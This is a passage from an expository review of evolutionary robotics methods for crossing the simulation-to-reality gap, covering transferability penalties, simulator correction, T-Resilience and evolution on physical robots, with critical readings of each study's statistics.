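Mouret and colleagues compared the penalty with several other methods that use the robot. One took the best controller from simulation and improved it on the robot in ten small steps. This helped significantly, but they report that the resulting walkers were still much worse than those from the penalty. This is the fairest of their comparisons because both methods used about ten robot trials. The result was probably poor because many simulation-only walkers started in a region where the real robot hardly moves, and ten small steps were too few to get out of it.

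Another method ran the whole evolution on the robot, with a population of four controllers for five generations. This took 20 trials, twice as many as the penalty method, but was still a tiny search. Even random testing might have done well, because there were only two numbers to adjust and many good settings. If one setting in ten made a good walker, 20 random settings would include at least one good one 88% of the time.

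The last alternative fitted a surrogate model to real fitness instead of disparity, using either the same weighted average or kriging, a more elaborate statistical method. These surrogates did better than simulation alone but not significantly better than evolution on the robot. This fits the argument that a few trials are not enough to predict fitness, but the lack of a significant difference with about ten runs is weak support.

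The penalty had the highest average real distance of all the methods, but the two papers differ on how certain that lead is. The short introduction reports p ≤ 0.006 for the claim that the penalty was best in reality. The full paper reports only p < 0.1 for the comparison with the hardware-based methods, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The smaller p-value is also hard to reconcile with the averages in the table, which can't produce a two-sided p-value below about 0.01 even against the simulation-only control. It may come from a one-sided test or from more runs.

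The comparison between the penalty and hardware evolution is therefore unresolved, even for this robot. It also covers only very small numbers of trials. The 20 ten-second trials of hardware evolution amounted to a little over three minutes of walking, and a longer search on the robot would presumably have found better walkers.

### Does a higher simulated score mean worse transfer?

Koos and colleagues based the method on the idea that simulated fitness conflicts with transfer, because the controllers that perform best in simulation tend to exploit its errors. Adding diversity to the control seems to confirm this, since it raised the average simulated distance from 1,294 to 1,379 mm while the average real distance fell from 411 to 385 mm.

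The fall of 26 mm is too small to distinguish from chance. With ten runs per method and a standard deviation of about 425 mm, we would expect the two averages to differ by about 190 mm by chance alone. A better search in the same simulator therefore brought no visible benefit on the robot.

The maps of all the controller settings are better evidence. The simulated map has four main peaks, while the real one seems to have only one. The high-fitness areas of the two maps overlap in a single small zone. A search guided only by simulated distance can climb any of the four peaks, and some of them produce walkers that barely move in reality.

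The peaks differ partly because the simulator is unreliable for unstable gaits and for any gait in which a foot scrapes, skids or pushes off at an awkward angle. Fast gaits tend to be less stable, so a search for distance favors the kinds of gait that the simulator models least accurately.

However, many settings in the maps had both high fitness and good transfer. They gave more than 900 mm in simulation and on the robot, which is about as good as a gait tuned by hand. The search without a penalty had no mechanism for favoring them over settings that scored slightly higher in simulation but failed on the robot.

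The conflict does not appear in every experiment. On van Diggelen's six walking bodies, the controllers that were fastest in simulation did not lose more in transfer than the median ones. Whether the top scorers are also the worst exploiters probably depends on where the simulator's errors lie.

### Good behaviors that the penalty rejects

A penalty on disparity removes behaviors that the simulator gets wrong, including those that work better in reality than in simulation. Suppose a gait covers 300 mm in the simulator, where its feet slip, and 1,200 mm on the robot, where they grip. Its low simulated fitness and high disparity both count against it. If the program happened to test it on the robot, the researchers would see it walk very well, but the surrogate would record a large disparity and steer the search away from similar gaits.

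The disparity formula measures only how far apart the two paths are, so it can't distinguish this case from an exploit. A researcher could keep any controller that does well in a robot trial, whatever its disparity, but the search would still not look for more like it.

In the walking experiment, the controllers found with the penalty averaged 848 mm on the robot, a little over half the roughly 1,500 mm that the best settings on the maps covered in both simulation and reality. Mouret and colleagues acknowledge that their method found neither optimum. We can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the penalty rejecting good behaviors and how much from the small number of trials or a cautious limit on predicted disparity.

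The group later developed a method that relies less on the simulator. It uses simulation to build a collection of thousands of different gaits, then tries a few on the robot and keeps the one that works best. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis report that about a dozen robot tests were enough to find good gaits for a damaged six-legged robot, even though the simulated robot was intact. The method can benefit from a gait that does better in reality than in simulation, but to be in the collection, the gait must score higher in simulation than others of its kind.

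### Later uses of the penalty

Cully and Mouret (2016) reported the most detailed later test in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*. Their robot had six legs and 18 motors, and its controllers had 24 parameters instead of two. They wanted a collection of controllers that would each take the robot to a different place within three seconds. Their algorithm rewarded controllers for reaching new places and for having a lower predicted disparity than others that ended up nearby. The surrogate described each gait by which feet touched the ground at each moment.

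Cully and Mouret did five runs, each with 60 robot trials, and got a median of 375 controllers per run in about two and a half hours. They tested 30 controllers from each run on the robot. The median distance between where the robot ended up in simulation and in reality was 13.5 cm. They don't consider this very large, given the robot's size, its loose joints and the imprecision of its position tracking. But the tested controllers were meant to move the robot only 20 to 60 cm, so the typical error was about a quarter to two thirds of the intended distance.

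The researchers had chosen these controllers for their low predicted disparity, dividing the area around the robot into 30 parts and taking the controller with the lowest value from each. Even so, every run included some that ended up very far from their predicted position, in regions where the surrogate was wrong.

For comparison, they evolved single controllers for one fixed target, also with the penalty. The median error was 23.4 cm after two robot trials and 4.5 cm after 20. This is some of the best evidence that the surrogate learns something useful, because more simulated evolution alone should not bring the robot closer to its simulated path. However, they did only five runs and had no condition without the penalty.

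A simulation-only control would have been easy to add. In a separate experiment, Cully and Mouret had turned the penalty off and evolved 40 collections purely in simulation. They noticed that some of the controllers for hard-to-reach places exploited simulator errors to move in ways impossible in reality. They could have run 30 controllers from a few of those collections on the robot.

Cully and Mouret also overstate the earlier walking result. They write that the penalty's walker covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality, against 1.29 m and 0.41 m for simulation alone. The figures for simulation alone are averages over ten runs, but those for the penalty are close to the results of its best single walker. The penalty's averages were 0.91 m and 0.85 m, so on average it doubled the real distance, whereas their figures give a factor of 2.7.

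In *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues (2013) applied the penalty to DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid robot that falls easily when its steps are slightly irregular. The method's inventors have also used it for damage recovery on a six-legged robot and compared it with a method that corrects the simulator. According to Cully and Mouret, the four-legged, six-legged and humanoid robots all learned to walk with no more than 25 robot tests. At least one of the inventors took part in each of these studies, so none is an independent replication.

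Other projects have used parts of this idea. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020), a review, describes a study that measured the disparity between simulation and reality across a range of designs for a flapping robot, whose movements are hard to simulate. It also describes robots made of living tissue, whose designers first discarded simulated designs that stopped working when noise disturbed their control, then built some of the rest and used the results to restrict the next round of simulated designs. These robots are very different from a Khepera or an e-puck, but the projects don't test whether the penalty works better than using the same number of robot trials in another way.

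No outside laboratory appears to have repeated either of the 2013 comparisons. *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (2018), which describes evolution on a physical robot, says that guiding the search toward behaviors that match reality may let some solutions transfer directly, but that transfer remains difficult, especially in complex environments.

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis would like future simulators to report how much confidence to place in each fitness value, which would provide a penalty without robot trials. One way they suggest is to run each controller many times with different settings, such as friction, and distrust it if the results vary widely. This would catch gaits that depend on an exact friction value. But researchers would again have to guess what to vary, and in the T-maze experiment the controllers that coped best with varied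 simulations were not the ones that worked on the robot.

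## Correcting the simulator with robot measurements

Simulator co-evolution uses robot trials to repair the simulator, whereas a transferability penalty steers the search away from behaviors the simulator gets wrong. The two best-known versions of co-evolution, both from around 2004, score candidate simulators differently, which affects the errors each can find.

### Two ways to score a simulator

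Bongard and Lipson (2004), in *Automated Robot Function Recovery after Unanticipated Failure or Environmental Change*, designed a version of simulator co-evolution for a robot that suffers unexpected damage where nobody can repair it. As in the basic cycle, the robot's sensor readings determine which simulator the next controller evolves in. Each candidate simulator has to reproduce the readings from every controller the robot has run so far.

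In an earlier version, Bongard and Lipson compared only the distances that the simulated robot and the target robot traveled. This often misled the search, because small differences in a legged robot quickly grow into large ones. In one example, they compared a simulated robot with one motor weakened by 10% to the same robot with that motor weakened by 20%. One sensor's readings stayed similar for about 250 time steps and then diverged. An almost correct simulator could therefore be far off in distance by the end of a 1,000-step trial.

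The new score compares sensor readings over only the first 20 steps, before small errors have had time to grow. This makes a nearly correct simulator easier to recognize, but those steps cover only the first 2% of a trial, and the readings may still diverge later.

Zagal and Ruiz-del-Solar's version, Back to Reality, compares fitness. One of its tasks was teaching an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, to kick a ball. Klaus, Glette and Tørresen (2012), in *A Comparison of Sampling Strategies for Parameter Estimation of a Robot Simulator*, describe the method and use a score of the same kind in their own experiments:

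$$f(s) = \frac{1}{\sum_x \left(F_s(x) - F_{\text{real}}(x)\right)^2}$$

Here $F_s(x)$ is the fitness of controller $x$ in simulator $s$, $F_{\text{real}}(x)$ is its fitness on the robot, and the sum covers every controller the robot has run. The smaller the differences, the higher the simulator scores.

In the third step of Back to Reality, the controller learns on the robot for a while before the search returns to the simulator. Klaus and colleagues doubt that this is worth the robot time, because the simulator search does not use those extra trials. Even if it did, the trials would all involve similar controllers and so reveal little about the simulator.

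A fitness score is easy to measure, but different simulators can produce the same one. Suppose a gait covers 50 cm in simulation and 30 cm on the robot. Either reducing the simulated friction or weakening the simulated motors might bring the simulated distance down to 30 cm. But for a second gait, one corrected simulator might predict 45 cm and the other 20 cm. If the robot covers 22 cm with that gait, we can discard the simulator that predicted 45 cm.

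Bongard and Lipson's method can select robot trials this way, by finding the trial on which the best candidate simulators disagree most. In the 2004 experiment, however, the robot ran the controller with the highest simulated fitness. Klaus and colleagues say the method was always used this way in evolutionary robotics, but a 2006 experiment on a real robot used disagreement to choose trials.

### Experiments in which the "real" robot was simulated

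The "physical" robot in Bongard and Lipson's 2004 paper was also a simulation, as a footnote explains. It had four legs, eight motorized joints and a neural network with 68 connections. The researchers ran the method ten times in each of 13 situations, such as losing a leg, having a joint jam or standing on a slope.

Four trials on the target robot were reportedly enough to restore its performance completely in most cases. In a comparison run, evolving controllers directly on a damaged target robot took 3,550 trials and recovered only 80% of the robot's original performance.

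The saving in trials is very large, but the problem was much easier than correcting a real robot's simulator. The simulator and its target were identical except for the change the researchers had introduced. The search for a better simulator could remove a body part, make one heavier, weaken a motor, disable a sensor, jam a joint or tilt the floor. For most of the 13 situations, some combination of these changes would have made the simulator exactly right. A real robot also differs from its simulator in ways that nobody has listed.

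Lipson and colleagues summarize a related experiment with 50 runs. The default simulator had the wrong masses for nine body parts and the wrong time lags for eight sensors. With controllers from this simulator, the target robot moved at random and made no real progress. Controllers from the corrected simulators transferred smoothly.

The target was presumably simulated too, since the plots show the exact error in every mass and lag, so this comparison is less impressive than it would be on a physical robot. The method estimated the time lags better than the masses. Transfer improved even though the masses were only approximately right, which suggests that a simulator may not need exact masses to be useful.

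Klaus and colleagues compared ways of choosing the robot trials, again with a simulation in place of the robot. Their controllers had 24 parameters and moved a four-legged walker. The simulator and the simulated "reality" used the same physics software and differed in only three numbers, two for friction and one for bounciness. Each method could use ten trials in "reality", and the researchers repeated the process 40 times.

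Controllers evolved in a simulator with random settings had an average fitness of about 0.9 in "reality". Evolving controllers directly in "reality", with 10,000 evaluations, gave a fitness of 1.33. The three methods that favored controllers with high simulated fitness reached at least 1.3 after three trials. Choosing trials by disagreement alone was only slightly better than choosing controllers at random, but a rule that combined disagreement with high simulated fitness produced a nearly perfect result after one trial.

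The combined rule probably worked well because it measured the kinds of controllers the search was likely to return. Simulator errors about controllers that walk badly are harmless unless they make those controllers look good.

The averages level off after three or four trials because the simulator was almost exactly right by then. That was possible only because the right values of all three numbers were among those the method could find. The experiment is therefore a fairly good comparison of ways to choose trials, but it can't show how many trials a physical robot would need.

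### The four-legged robot of 2006

Bongard and Lipson then worked with Victor Zykov on a physical robot with four legs and eight motorized joints. The robot started with no information about how its parts were connected. It made one random movement, recorded how its body tilted, and evolved 15 candidate models of itself that could explain the readings. It then made the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, and repeated the process until it had made 16 movements.

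The researchers compared this method with two that chose movements at random. One made all 16 movements before fitting any models, while the other updated its models after each movement. All three used about the same amount of computation, and each had 30 runs.

| How the robot chose its movements | Runs that found the correct body plan | Mean model error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, models fitted at the end | 7 of 30 | 9.62 |
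| At random, models updated each time | 8 of 30 | 9.70 |
| By disagreement between models | 13 of 30 | 7.31 |

The difference between 13 and 7 correct body plans could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.17). The difference in model error is far too large to be chance, given standard deviations of less than 1.5 cm and 30 runs per method. After the researchers removed part of a leg, the disagreement method also gave the best estimate of the leg's new length, with an average error of 2.17 cm, against 5.60 and 4.55 cm for the random methods.

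These results show that choosing movements by disagreement makes the models fit the robot better, but they aren't evidence that controllers transfer better. To test transfer, the researchers took one model from the run whose final models disagreed least, evolved a controller in it 30 times, and ran all 30 controllers on the robot along with 30 random movement patterns. Unlike the random patterns, the evolved controllers clearly tended to move the robot forward. The distances the robot travelled still differed somewhat from the predictions, which the researchers attributed mostly to friction and to symmetrical postures from which the robot could tip either way.

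Thirty controllers is a large sample for this literature, but all of them came from the same corrected simulator, so as evidence about simulator correction, the experiment is closer to one success in one try. The researchers chose that simulator fairly, without looking at how its controllers performed. However, it was the most promising of 30 attempts to correct the simulator, and 17 of those ended with the wrong body plan. A single run of the method would probably have produced a worse simulator.

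Random movements are also an easy comparison to beat. A controller trained in a rough, hand-built simulator would presumably have moved the robot forward too. Without a test of such a controller, we can't tell how much the corrections improved transfer or whether they removed any exploits. Still, it is remarkable that the robot learned to walk in a simulator it had largely built from its own data.

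### A direct comparison on a six-legged robot

Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, compared this approach, which they call self-modeling, with a transferability penalty on a physical robot with six legs and 18 motors. Its gait was determined by 24 parameters. They tested the robot undamaged and with five kinds of damage, and ran each method five times per condition. In total, they evaluated about 4,000 controllers on the robot.

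T-Resilience applies the transferability penalty using a simulator of the undamaged robot. If a leg breaks, gaits that depend on that leg go much farther in the simulator than on the robot, and the surrogate model learns to predict a high disparity for similar gaits. The search then favors gaits that don't need the broken leg, without a diagnosis of the damage. Each run used 25 three-second trials on the robot and took about 20 minutes.

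Two of the other methods searched directly on the robot. Local search made a random change to the current gait and kept it if the robot went farther. A policy gradient method tried 15 variations at a time, estimated which parameters to raise or lower, and adjusted them. Self-modeling first corrected the simulator and then evolved a gait in it.

The table shows how many centimeters farther the median T-Resilience gait went in three seconds. The researchers compared the methods after about 25 robot trials and again after about 20 minutes, and the last column gives the range across the two comparisons.

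| Condition of the robot | Lead over local search, same trials | Lead over local search, same time | Lead over self-modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 59 | 45 | 64 to 72 |
| One leg without power | 34 | 33 | 42 to 63 |
| One leg shortened | 29 | 18 | 63 to 74 |
| Hind leg missing | 9 | 2 | 30 to 38 |
| Middle leg missing | 46 | 42 | not tested |
| Two legs missing | 18 | 10 | not tested |

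T-Resilience led in every comparison, including all four conditions in which the researchers tested it against the policy gradient method. Its lead over local search was not statistically significant for the missing hind leg, or for the shortened leg when both methods had equal time, but five runs are too few to detect a moderate difference.

On the undamaged robot, the median gait from self-modeling covered only about 4 or 12 cm, depending on the comparison, while a standard hand-designed gait covered 78 cm. On the damaged robot, self-modeling found no gait that worked. Some of its controllers made the robot fall over or walk backward.

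Koos and colleagues give two reasons: the corrected models did not always match the robot's actual body, and gaits that worked in the models often failed on the robot. The results for the undamaged robot support the second reason. The starting simulator already had the right body, but gaits evolved purely in simulation still failed, apparently because of errors unrelated to damage.

The correction method had no way to fix such errors. For each leg, it could choose among six lengths for each of two segments and switch each of three motors on or off. That gives

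$$6^2 \times 2^3 = 288$$

possible legs, and $288^6$, or about 570 trillion, possible robots. None of these possibilities changes the friction of the floor or the way a foot slips. If an error in friction was what made a simulated gait look good, the method could choose among all 570 trillion robots without correcting it.

The data also matched the task poorly. Self-modeling learned from movements of one leg at a time, which are quicker to test than a full gait, but then used the corrected simulator to design gaits for six legs. Klaus and colleagues' results suggest that testing promising gaits would have been more useful.

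The comparison also favored T-Resilience because its final gait was the best of about 26 it had tried on the robot. Self-modeling used its robot trials on single-leg movements, so it had no similar set of tested gaits to choose from. Local search did keep the best gait it had tried, which makes it a fairer comparison. But the researchers did not evolve several gaits in the original simulator, test each on the robot and keep the best. As with the earlier experiments on the penalty, we therefore can't tell how much of the benefit came from the surrogate model and how much from having many tries.

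The inventors of T-Resilience also built and ran the rival methods. They set up self-modeling with a sensor inside the robot and no outside measurements. This is reasonable for a robot that has to recover by itself, but it makes the robot's body harder to identify. The experiment is good evidence that this version of self-modeling, with about this many trials, was much worse than the penalty, but weaker evidence against simulator correction in general.

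More trials might have helped. Koos and colleagues cite a simulated experiment by Bongard and Lipson that needed 600 to 1,500 tests to identify a robot's body consistently, and preliminary results from Zagal and colleagues suggesting that a humanoid robot would need thousands of tests to identify eight quantities. Running that many tests would remove much of the advantage over evolving controllers on the robot.

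In this experiment, the robot measured its own progress with a camera, and local search found gaits that made the camera system greatly overestimate the distance. T-Resilience tended to reject such gaits because the measured distance disagreed with the simulated one. A search that scores controllers on a real robot can therefore still exploit errors in the measurements.

### Can correction keep up with the search?

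The obvious objection to correcting a simulator is that robot data test it only on the behaviors that were measured. The next search can move to other behaviors, and it will tend to favor those that the corrected simulator still overrates. Those who use simulator co-evolution can reply that they keep correcting the simulator as the search proceeds. If a new controller exploits another error, the next robot trial will expose it and the next simulator will be corrected to account for it.

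A small invented example shows when this reply works. Suppose that there are only three gaits:

| Gait | Distance in the first simulator (cm) | Distance on the robot (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 |
| B | 90 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 60 |

The search first picks gait A, and the robot covers only 40 cm. If the correction changes only A's simulated distance, the search next picks B, which also falls short on the robot, and it reaches C, the best gait on the robot, on the third trial. But if the same friction error inflated the simulated distances of both A and B, correcting it after the first trial lowers both scores, and the search finds C on the second trial.

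The number of trials depends on how many separate errors the search can exploit. Even the slow version finishes quickly with three gaits, but with 24 parameters and a simulator with dozens of errors, it might not finish before the robot wears out.

Repeated correction also fails if none of the simulator's adjustable quantities can represent the error. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis give the example of air resistance in a simulator that doesn't model air. The method might raise the simulated friction until a fast gait slows down by the right amount. The simulator would then match that trial but be wrong about slow gaits, which it may have simulated correctly before. This is one of their reasons for preferring the penalty. Kriegman and colleagues had the same problem with their soft robots, because no combination of friction settings corrected the direction of all nine.

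The evidence for the reply comes mostly from simulated targets. Klaus and colleagues repeatedly tested the fittest controller on a simulated target and corrected the simulator, and their controllers soon did as well as those evolved directly on the target. But the method could correct every simulator error in that experiment. The two experiments on physical robots did not really test the reply, because the robot made its test movements first and the researchers then evolved gaits in the finished model. The researchers do not report feeding those gaits' failures back into the simulator in either experiment.

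Other work on tuning simulators also improved the fit without showing better transfer. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) adjusted physics simulators to reproduce recorded movements of a real robot arm. The tuned simulators matched the recordings more closely, and the paper concludes that learned behaviors should transfer more readily. That is plausible, but matching recorded movements doesn't show that a simulator will be accurate for new movements found by a search. Even after tuning, different simulators were better in different situations, so settings that fit one set of movements may not fit another.

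A more recent approach corrects the commands instead of the physics. Hanna and Stone's grounded action transformation (2017) uses robot data to train a model of how the robot responds to each motor command. During training in simulation, the program replaces each command with one that makes the simulated robot respond as the real one would. With this method, a real NAO, a small humanoid robot, walked over 40% faster than with the hand-tuned gait it started from. Because the improvement is measured against the starting gait, it includes whatever training in the uncorrected simulator would have achieved. Their 2017 comparison with injected noise used a second simulator in place of a real robot, so it doesn't show which method works better on hardware.

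To show that a correction removed an exploit, researchers need to rescore the old controllers in the corrected simulator and then run newly evolved ones on the robot. A better fit to the robot measurements is not enough, and neither is a controller that works on the robot. The Habitat study did the first step for wall-sliding, but the researchers had found that error themselves.

Correction and the penalty could also be combined, though Koos and colleagues left this for future work. T-Resilience struggled when the robot lost a hind leg, because about half of its trial gaits tipped the robot over and the program discarded them. The simulator still had six legs, so most of the gaits it rated highly were useless on the robot. Koos and colleagues suggest that in such cases the robot should first run Bongard and Lipson's method to get a roughly correct model of its body, then use the penalty to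 avoid the remaining errors. Each method would then handle the errors it seems better suited to, since a missing leg is easier to represent in a simulator than a slipping foot.

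## Evolving and testing on physical robots

However well researchers correct a simulator, the next search may find an error they missed. Scoring every controller on the physical robot avoids this problem because there is no simulator to exploit. Floreano and Mondada (1994) argued for this approach in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, when almost everyone evolved controllers in simulation. Their reasons were that any simulator restricts what a robot can experience and that nobody can guarantee a smooth transfer to the physical robot.

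They evolved neural networks on a Khepera that drove around a looped corridor 8 to 12 cm wide. Fitness was

$$\Phi = V(1-\sqrt{\Delta v})(1-i)$$

where $V$ is the average speed of the wheels, $\Delta v$ is the difference between them, and $i$ is the reading of the most strongly activated proximity sensor. Jakobi and colleagues used a similar formula a year later but left out the last factor, which lowers the score whenever the robot comes close to something.

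After about 50 generations, the best networks drove smoothly around the corridor without touching the walls. Their top speed was 48 mm/s, although the robot could reach 80. Floreano and Mondada attribute this to the sensors, which the network read only every 300 ms. At full speed, the robot would have traveled 24 mm between readings and often hit a wall before detecting it. A simulator that updated the sensors continuously would probably have rewarded faster driving. Evolution on the physical robot selected for speeds that suited the delay, so no one had to model it.

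Floreano and Mondada then tried some of the best networks among unfamiliar objects, in full sunlight and on other Kheperas. The robots avoided every object, so these networks evidently did not depend on the details of one corridor or one robot. The paper does not give the number of networks tested.

### What limits the number of runs

Each network drove for 24 seconds, and the robot then moved at random for 5 seconds before the next one took over. With 80 networks per generation, a generation took about 39 minutes. A run of 100 generations involved 8,000 evaluations and took 65 hours. By the earlier calculation, distinguishing a 70% success rate from a 90% one requires 62 runs per method, which would take one Khepera 168 days.

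Later experiments used far fewer evaluations. Gongora, Passow and Hopgood (2009), in *Robustness analysis of evolutionary controller tuning using real systems*, tuned the controllers of a small indoor helicopter. Howard and Elfes (2019), in *A Staged Approach to Evolving Real-world UAV Controllers*, did the same for a multirotor drone. The Oslo experiment in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* evolved a four-legged robot's gait together with its leg length, which motors could adjust between trials.

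| Experiment | Time per evaluation | Evaluations per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khepera, navigation | 24 s of driving, 5 s of random movement | 8,000 | at least 3 |
| Helicopter, heading | 20 s of running, 20 s of cooling | 600 | at least 3 |
| Drone on a short tether | up to 60 s of flight, with two repeats after a success | about 900 | 10 |
| Four-legged robot | up to about 60 s, including resets | 64 | 3 at each of two voltages |

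The four-legged robot needed so few evaluations partly because it was already programmed to walk. Evolution adjusted only ten numbers, such as step length and shin length. The Oslo researchers stopped at eight generations because they saw little improvement after the sixth in early tests. They left a comparison between evolution and random settings for future work.

Wear and resets also limit the number of runs. Floreano and Mondada chose the Khepera because most robots of the time would have broken down, and it kept working through weeks of collisions. Gongora and colleagues had to pause their runs to keep the helicopter from overheating. They completed fewer runs during the altitude tests because a cooling fan would have disturbed the altitude sensor. The four-legged robot needed a person's help every one to five minutes, usually because it had fallen or come too close to the edge of the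 test area. Howard and Elfes largely solved this problem for drones with a rig that supplies power through a cable, returns the drone to its starting position, and can run unattended for over a week.

Battery life can make evolution on a physical robot impractically slow. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada evolved controllers for a Khepera robot that had to return to a charging area before its power ran out. The real battery lasted 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge, so they estimated that a full run would take about six years. They replaced it with a simulated battery that lasted 20 seconds and recharged instantly, and the run took ten days.

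The experiment used physical hardware with a simulated battery. The best robot returned to the charging area with about a tenth of its energy left, less than two seconds before it would have stopped. With a real battery that drained unevenly, it might not have made it back.

These experiments show that evolution on a robot is feasible, but because none had a simulation-only control, they don't show how many exploits it avoids. *OPTIMISING A FLYING ROBOT* (Passow and Gongora, 2008) found that an evolved heading controller performed better than a hand-tuned one on the real helicopter, but it did not test a controller evolved only in simulation.

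### Lucky trials

A physical robot never repeats a trial exactly, so a controller can get the highest score by luck. Suppose 20 controllers each have an average score of 50, with a standard deviation of 10 between trials. If they are tested once each, the highest score will be about 69 on average, but the controller that earned it will average 50 in later trials.

Gongora and colleagues saw something similar with the helicopter. Their algorithm always copied the best controller into the next generation, so the best score could never have fallen in a noise-free simulator, but on the helicopter it sometimes did. At the end, they tested several of the best controllers repeatedly and chose the one with the most consistent results.

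They conclude that evolution on real systems always produces robustness, because a controller must do well again in each generation to survive. This mechanism is plausible, but random variation in a simulator would have a similar effect, and they did not compare the two.

Chance affected scores much less on the four-legged robot. The Oslo researchers retested five evolved controllers ten times each on another day, and each controller's average speed was within about 3% of its original score. Whether a single trial is enough to score a controller depends on the robot and the task.

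### Exploits of the test setup

A controller evolved on a physical robot can still fail outside the laboratory. Evolution usually takes place in a special setup that protects the robot or measures its performance, and the controller can come to depend on that setup as it can on a simulator.

The helicopter is the clearest case. Each of its controllers calculated a motor command from the current error, the error's rate of change, and the accumulated error. Evolution set how strongly the controller responded to each, along with two limits on the accumulated error. Gongora and colleagues tuned the heading controller on a turntable, which let the helicopter rotate but not fly away. For the altitude controller, they built a light aluminum stand that let the helicopter rise to 1.4 m without tilting or turning.

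Springs supported the weight of the stand, but the motors still had to accelerate its mass, so the helicopter responded more slowly than in free flight. The evolved controller compensated with a strong response to accumulated error, which kept increasing the power while the helicopter lagged behind. When the researchers released the helicopter from the stand, it responded faster, so the controller overcorrected and the altitude became very unstable.

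The researchers then switched off the response to accumulated error, and the helicopter flew much better. This supports their explanation, although evolving new controllers on a lighter stand would have been a stronger test. The heading controller had a constant offset in free flight but was otherwise very reliable, presumably because the turntable changed the helicopter's movement less than the stand did.

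Gongora and colleagues acknowledge that restraining the helicopter on a stand brought back the reality gap. The stand worked like a physical simulator of free flight in which one quantity was wrong.

Howard and Elfes faced a similar problem on a larger scale. Two nylon wires held their drone near the floor so that a bad controller could not flip it over, but a drone can pull against such wires to stay level. The rig therefore ended any trial in which the drone rose above 18 cm, to stop it from what they call "cheating". They do not say whether they had seen a controller pull against the wires or only expected it.

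The cutoff did not make the controllers independent of the setup. Some earlier controllers had flown worse once the researchers took off the tether, and Howard and Elfes suggest two reasons. The short tether kept the drone from experiencing larger movements, and flying low gave it extra lift, because the floor deflects the air from the rotors. A common formula for this ground effect is

$$\frac{T}{T_\infty} = \frac{1}{1-\left(\frac{R}{4z}\right)^2}$$

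where $T$ is the thrust near the ground, $T_\infty$ is the thrust far from it at the same power, $R$ is the radius of the rotor and $z$ is its height. A rotor with a radius of 12 cm would get 33% more thrust at a height of 6 cm, 3% more at 18 cm and less than 1% more at 40 cm. A controller tuned close to the floor could therefore use too little power higher up.

To fix this, the researchers tried evolving controllers in two stages. First, the drone flew on the usual 22 cm tether until one controller completed the whole course three times. The program then made 20 randomly altered copies of that controller and continued evolution on a 62 cm tether, with a course that required larger movements. The researchers did ten runs of this method and ten with the short tether throughout, then flew the best controller from each run 20 times on a new course with the long tether.

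Five of the ten short-tether controllers struggled, often because they made the drone oscillate until the rig ended the trial. None of the ten two-stage controllers struggled. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The two-stage method also took fewer generations on average, 32.5 compared with 45.6.

These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's opening claim that "the only way to guarantee performance in reality is to evolve in reality". All the short-tether controllers had evolved on a real drone, but half struggled when the tether got longer. The comparison also favored the two-stage controllers, because they had already trained on the long tether. It doesn't show how they would fly outdoors with no tether, or separate the effect of larger movements from that of flying higher.

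A search can also exploit errors in the equipment that measures performance, as local search did with the camera on Koos and colleagues' six-legged robot. A better camera might fix this, but the researchers would first have to notice the error, as with a simulator.

Starting positions are a less obvious risk because each network on the Khepera began roughly where the previous one had stopped, so a network that got stuck in a corner could distort the next one's score. Floreano and Mondada added the five seconds of random movement to limit this, but they note that in the first generations, avoiding a crash still depended largely on where the robot started. The best homing robot also missed the charging area from a few starting positions, mostly by a few millimeters. It could reach the area from those positions if it was already moving, because its network kept some memory of what it had just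 done.

A controller's speed can also depend on the power supply. The four-legged robot was powered through a cable at a steady 14.8 volts. When the Oslo researchers lowered this to 12 volts, as might happen with a draining battery, the fastest of the five retested controllers slowed from 8.96 to 5.59 m per minute, a loss of 38%, while the slowest lost only 2%. The fastest controller may not have been exploiting the higher voltage, since fast gaits need strong motors and it was still the fastest at 12 volts. But its score at 14.8 volts was a poor guide to its speed on a weak battery.

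Evolving new controllers at 12 volts raised the top speed to just over 6 m per minute, only slightly more than the old controller's 5.59. The legs also became shorter on average. The researchers compare this to changing gear, because a shorter leg trades speed for force.

### Starting in simulation and finishing on the robot

Many researchers save robot time by doing most of the search in simulation and finishing on hardware. Nolfi, Floreano, Miglino and Mondada described this procedure in 1994, reportedly with 30,000 evaluations in simulation and 3,000 on the robot. If each evaluation took 29 seconds, as in the Khepera navigation experiment, the 3,000 would take about a day, while running all 33,000 on the robot would take 11 days.

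The hardware phase can remove an exploit because a controller that depends on a simulator error scores badly on the robot and loses to variants that don't depend on it. But this works only if the search can find better variants by making small changes to the controller. If one altered copy in 20 performs noticeably better on the robot, 100 trials will almost certainly include at least one. If only one in 1,000 does, the chance is about 10%.

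This may explain why the procedure has had mixed results. The Khepera controllers that Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi evolved from recorded sensor readings recovered after a few generations on the robot, and Meeden's light-seekers also improved. A Khepera with a flawed network still moves and responds to its sensors, so a slightly better network gets a slightly better score. But many of the walking controllers from simulation hardly moved Mouret and colleagues' four-legged robot, and ten steps of local search were too few to fix them.

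The two-stage drone experiment followed the same logic, with the short tether in place of a simulator. Howard and Elfes changed tethers as soon as one controller could fly the course. This gave the second stage a working controller to start from and left the search less time to adapt to the short tether. A researcher who starts in simulation could also switch to the robot before simulated fitness has stopped rising, since the last improvements may depend on simulator errors.

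The second stage also needs a varied population of controllers. By the end of a long search, most controllers are nearly the same, so small changes may never remove an exploit they share. Howard and Elfes altered each setting in their 20 copies by up to 25% of its allowed range. Their algorithm could also adjust how much it varied the controllers, and it increased the variation within two generations of the switch to the second stage.

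Starting with a working controller doesn't guarantee that evolution can adapt it to a new task, however. In a variant of the homing experiment, Floreano and Mondada added obstacles to the arena once the robot could find the charging area. After almost 1,000 hours, the best robots could reach the area from only a few starting positions. Both stages took place on the physical robot, so simulator errors can't explain the difficulty. The new task may have been too different from the old one.

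### Preventing an exploit and detecting one

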